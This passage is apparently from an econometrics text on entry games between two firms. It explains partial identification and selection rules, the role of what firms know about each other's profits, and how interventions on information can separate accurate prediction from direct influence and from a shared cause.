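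Adding a selection rule narrows the range to a single answer, which depends on the rule. If a coin toss decides the contested markets, both losses are 0.5. If firm 1 always gets them, d₁ is 0.6 and d₂ is 0.375. The counts can't show which rule is right. Reporting the whole range is called *partial identification*. In 2009, Federico Ciliberto and Tamer applied it to airlines' choices of routes, allowing each airline to affect its rivals differently.

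Some policy questions have one answer despite the range. If the government bans firm 2, firm 1 enters whenever u₁ is above 0, so it enters 80 of the 160 markets, up from 65. Calculating the new figure requires neither a selection rule nor the exact value of d₁.

These calculations assume that each firm knows the other's profit. If each firm instead knows only its own uᵢ and the probability q that its rival will enter, it enters when uᵢ is above ½q, and the only correct forecast is q = 0.4. Both firms then enter in 16% of markets instead of 6.25%, neither enters in 36% instead of 25%, and their decisions are independent. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a modeller who is wrong about what the firms know will also estimate the payoffs incorrectly.

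### Telling accurate prediction from influence

Records of what agents did rarely include what they expected. This makes it hard to tell whether one agent predicts another at all. At least three kinds of process would produce the two firms' variances and covariance:

- **Accurate prediction.** Each firm foresees the other's output and responds with a slope of −½.
- **Direct influence.** B sees A's finished output before choosing and responds with a slope of −0.8.
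- **A shared cause.** Neither firm responds to the other, but some hidden condition, such as a shift in customers' tastes, raises one output whenever it lowers the other by the same amount. If this condition has variance 16/9 and each firm has separate noise of variance 4/9, the records match.

Dated records can rule out some explanations of the correlation. If B fixed its output before A's existed, B cannot have been responding to A's finished output. The researcher can also ask B's manager to write and seal forecasts of A's output before either firm produces. If these forecasts are no better than guessing the average, accurate prediction can't explain the correlation.

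Good forecasts are weaker evidence that B responds to A, because B's manager may foresee A's output perfectly and ignore it while a shared cause moves both firms. The forecasts don't give the strength of B's response either. If both firms foresee everything, B's forecast always equals a, so regressing b on the forecast has the same simultaneity problem as regressing b on a, and gives a slope of −0.8 instead of −½.

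Interventions on information distinguish the three processes. The table shows how b would change in each case.

| Intervention | Accurate prediction | Direct influence | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A's output by 1, and tell B beforehand | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Raise A's output by 1 after B has made its forecast, without telling B | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Raise B's forecast of a by 1, and leave a unchanged | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

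In the second row's experiment, B still sees A's finished output if it normally does. A researcher who ran only this experiment could not distinguish accurate prediction from a shared cause, and one who ran only the first experiment would have to distinguish −0.5 from −0.8 in noisy data.

A researcher can change B's forecast without deceiving anyone. Suppose A is committed to making 10 units in each of many similar markets, and the researcher tells B's managers this in a random half of them. The informed managers expect 10 and make 7 on average, while the others still expect 8 and make 8. Dividing the −1 difference in output by the 2-unit difference in forecasts gives a response of −½. The researcher should still ask both groups what they expect. If some of the informed managers don't believe the announcement, their average forecast rises by less than 2, and dividing by 2 would make B's response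 look weaker than it is.
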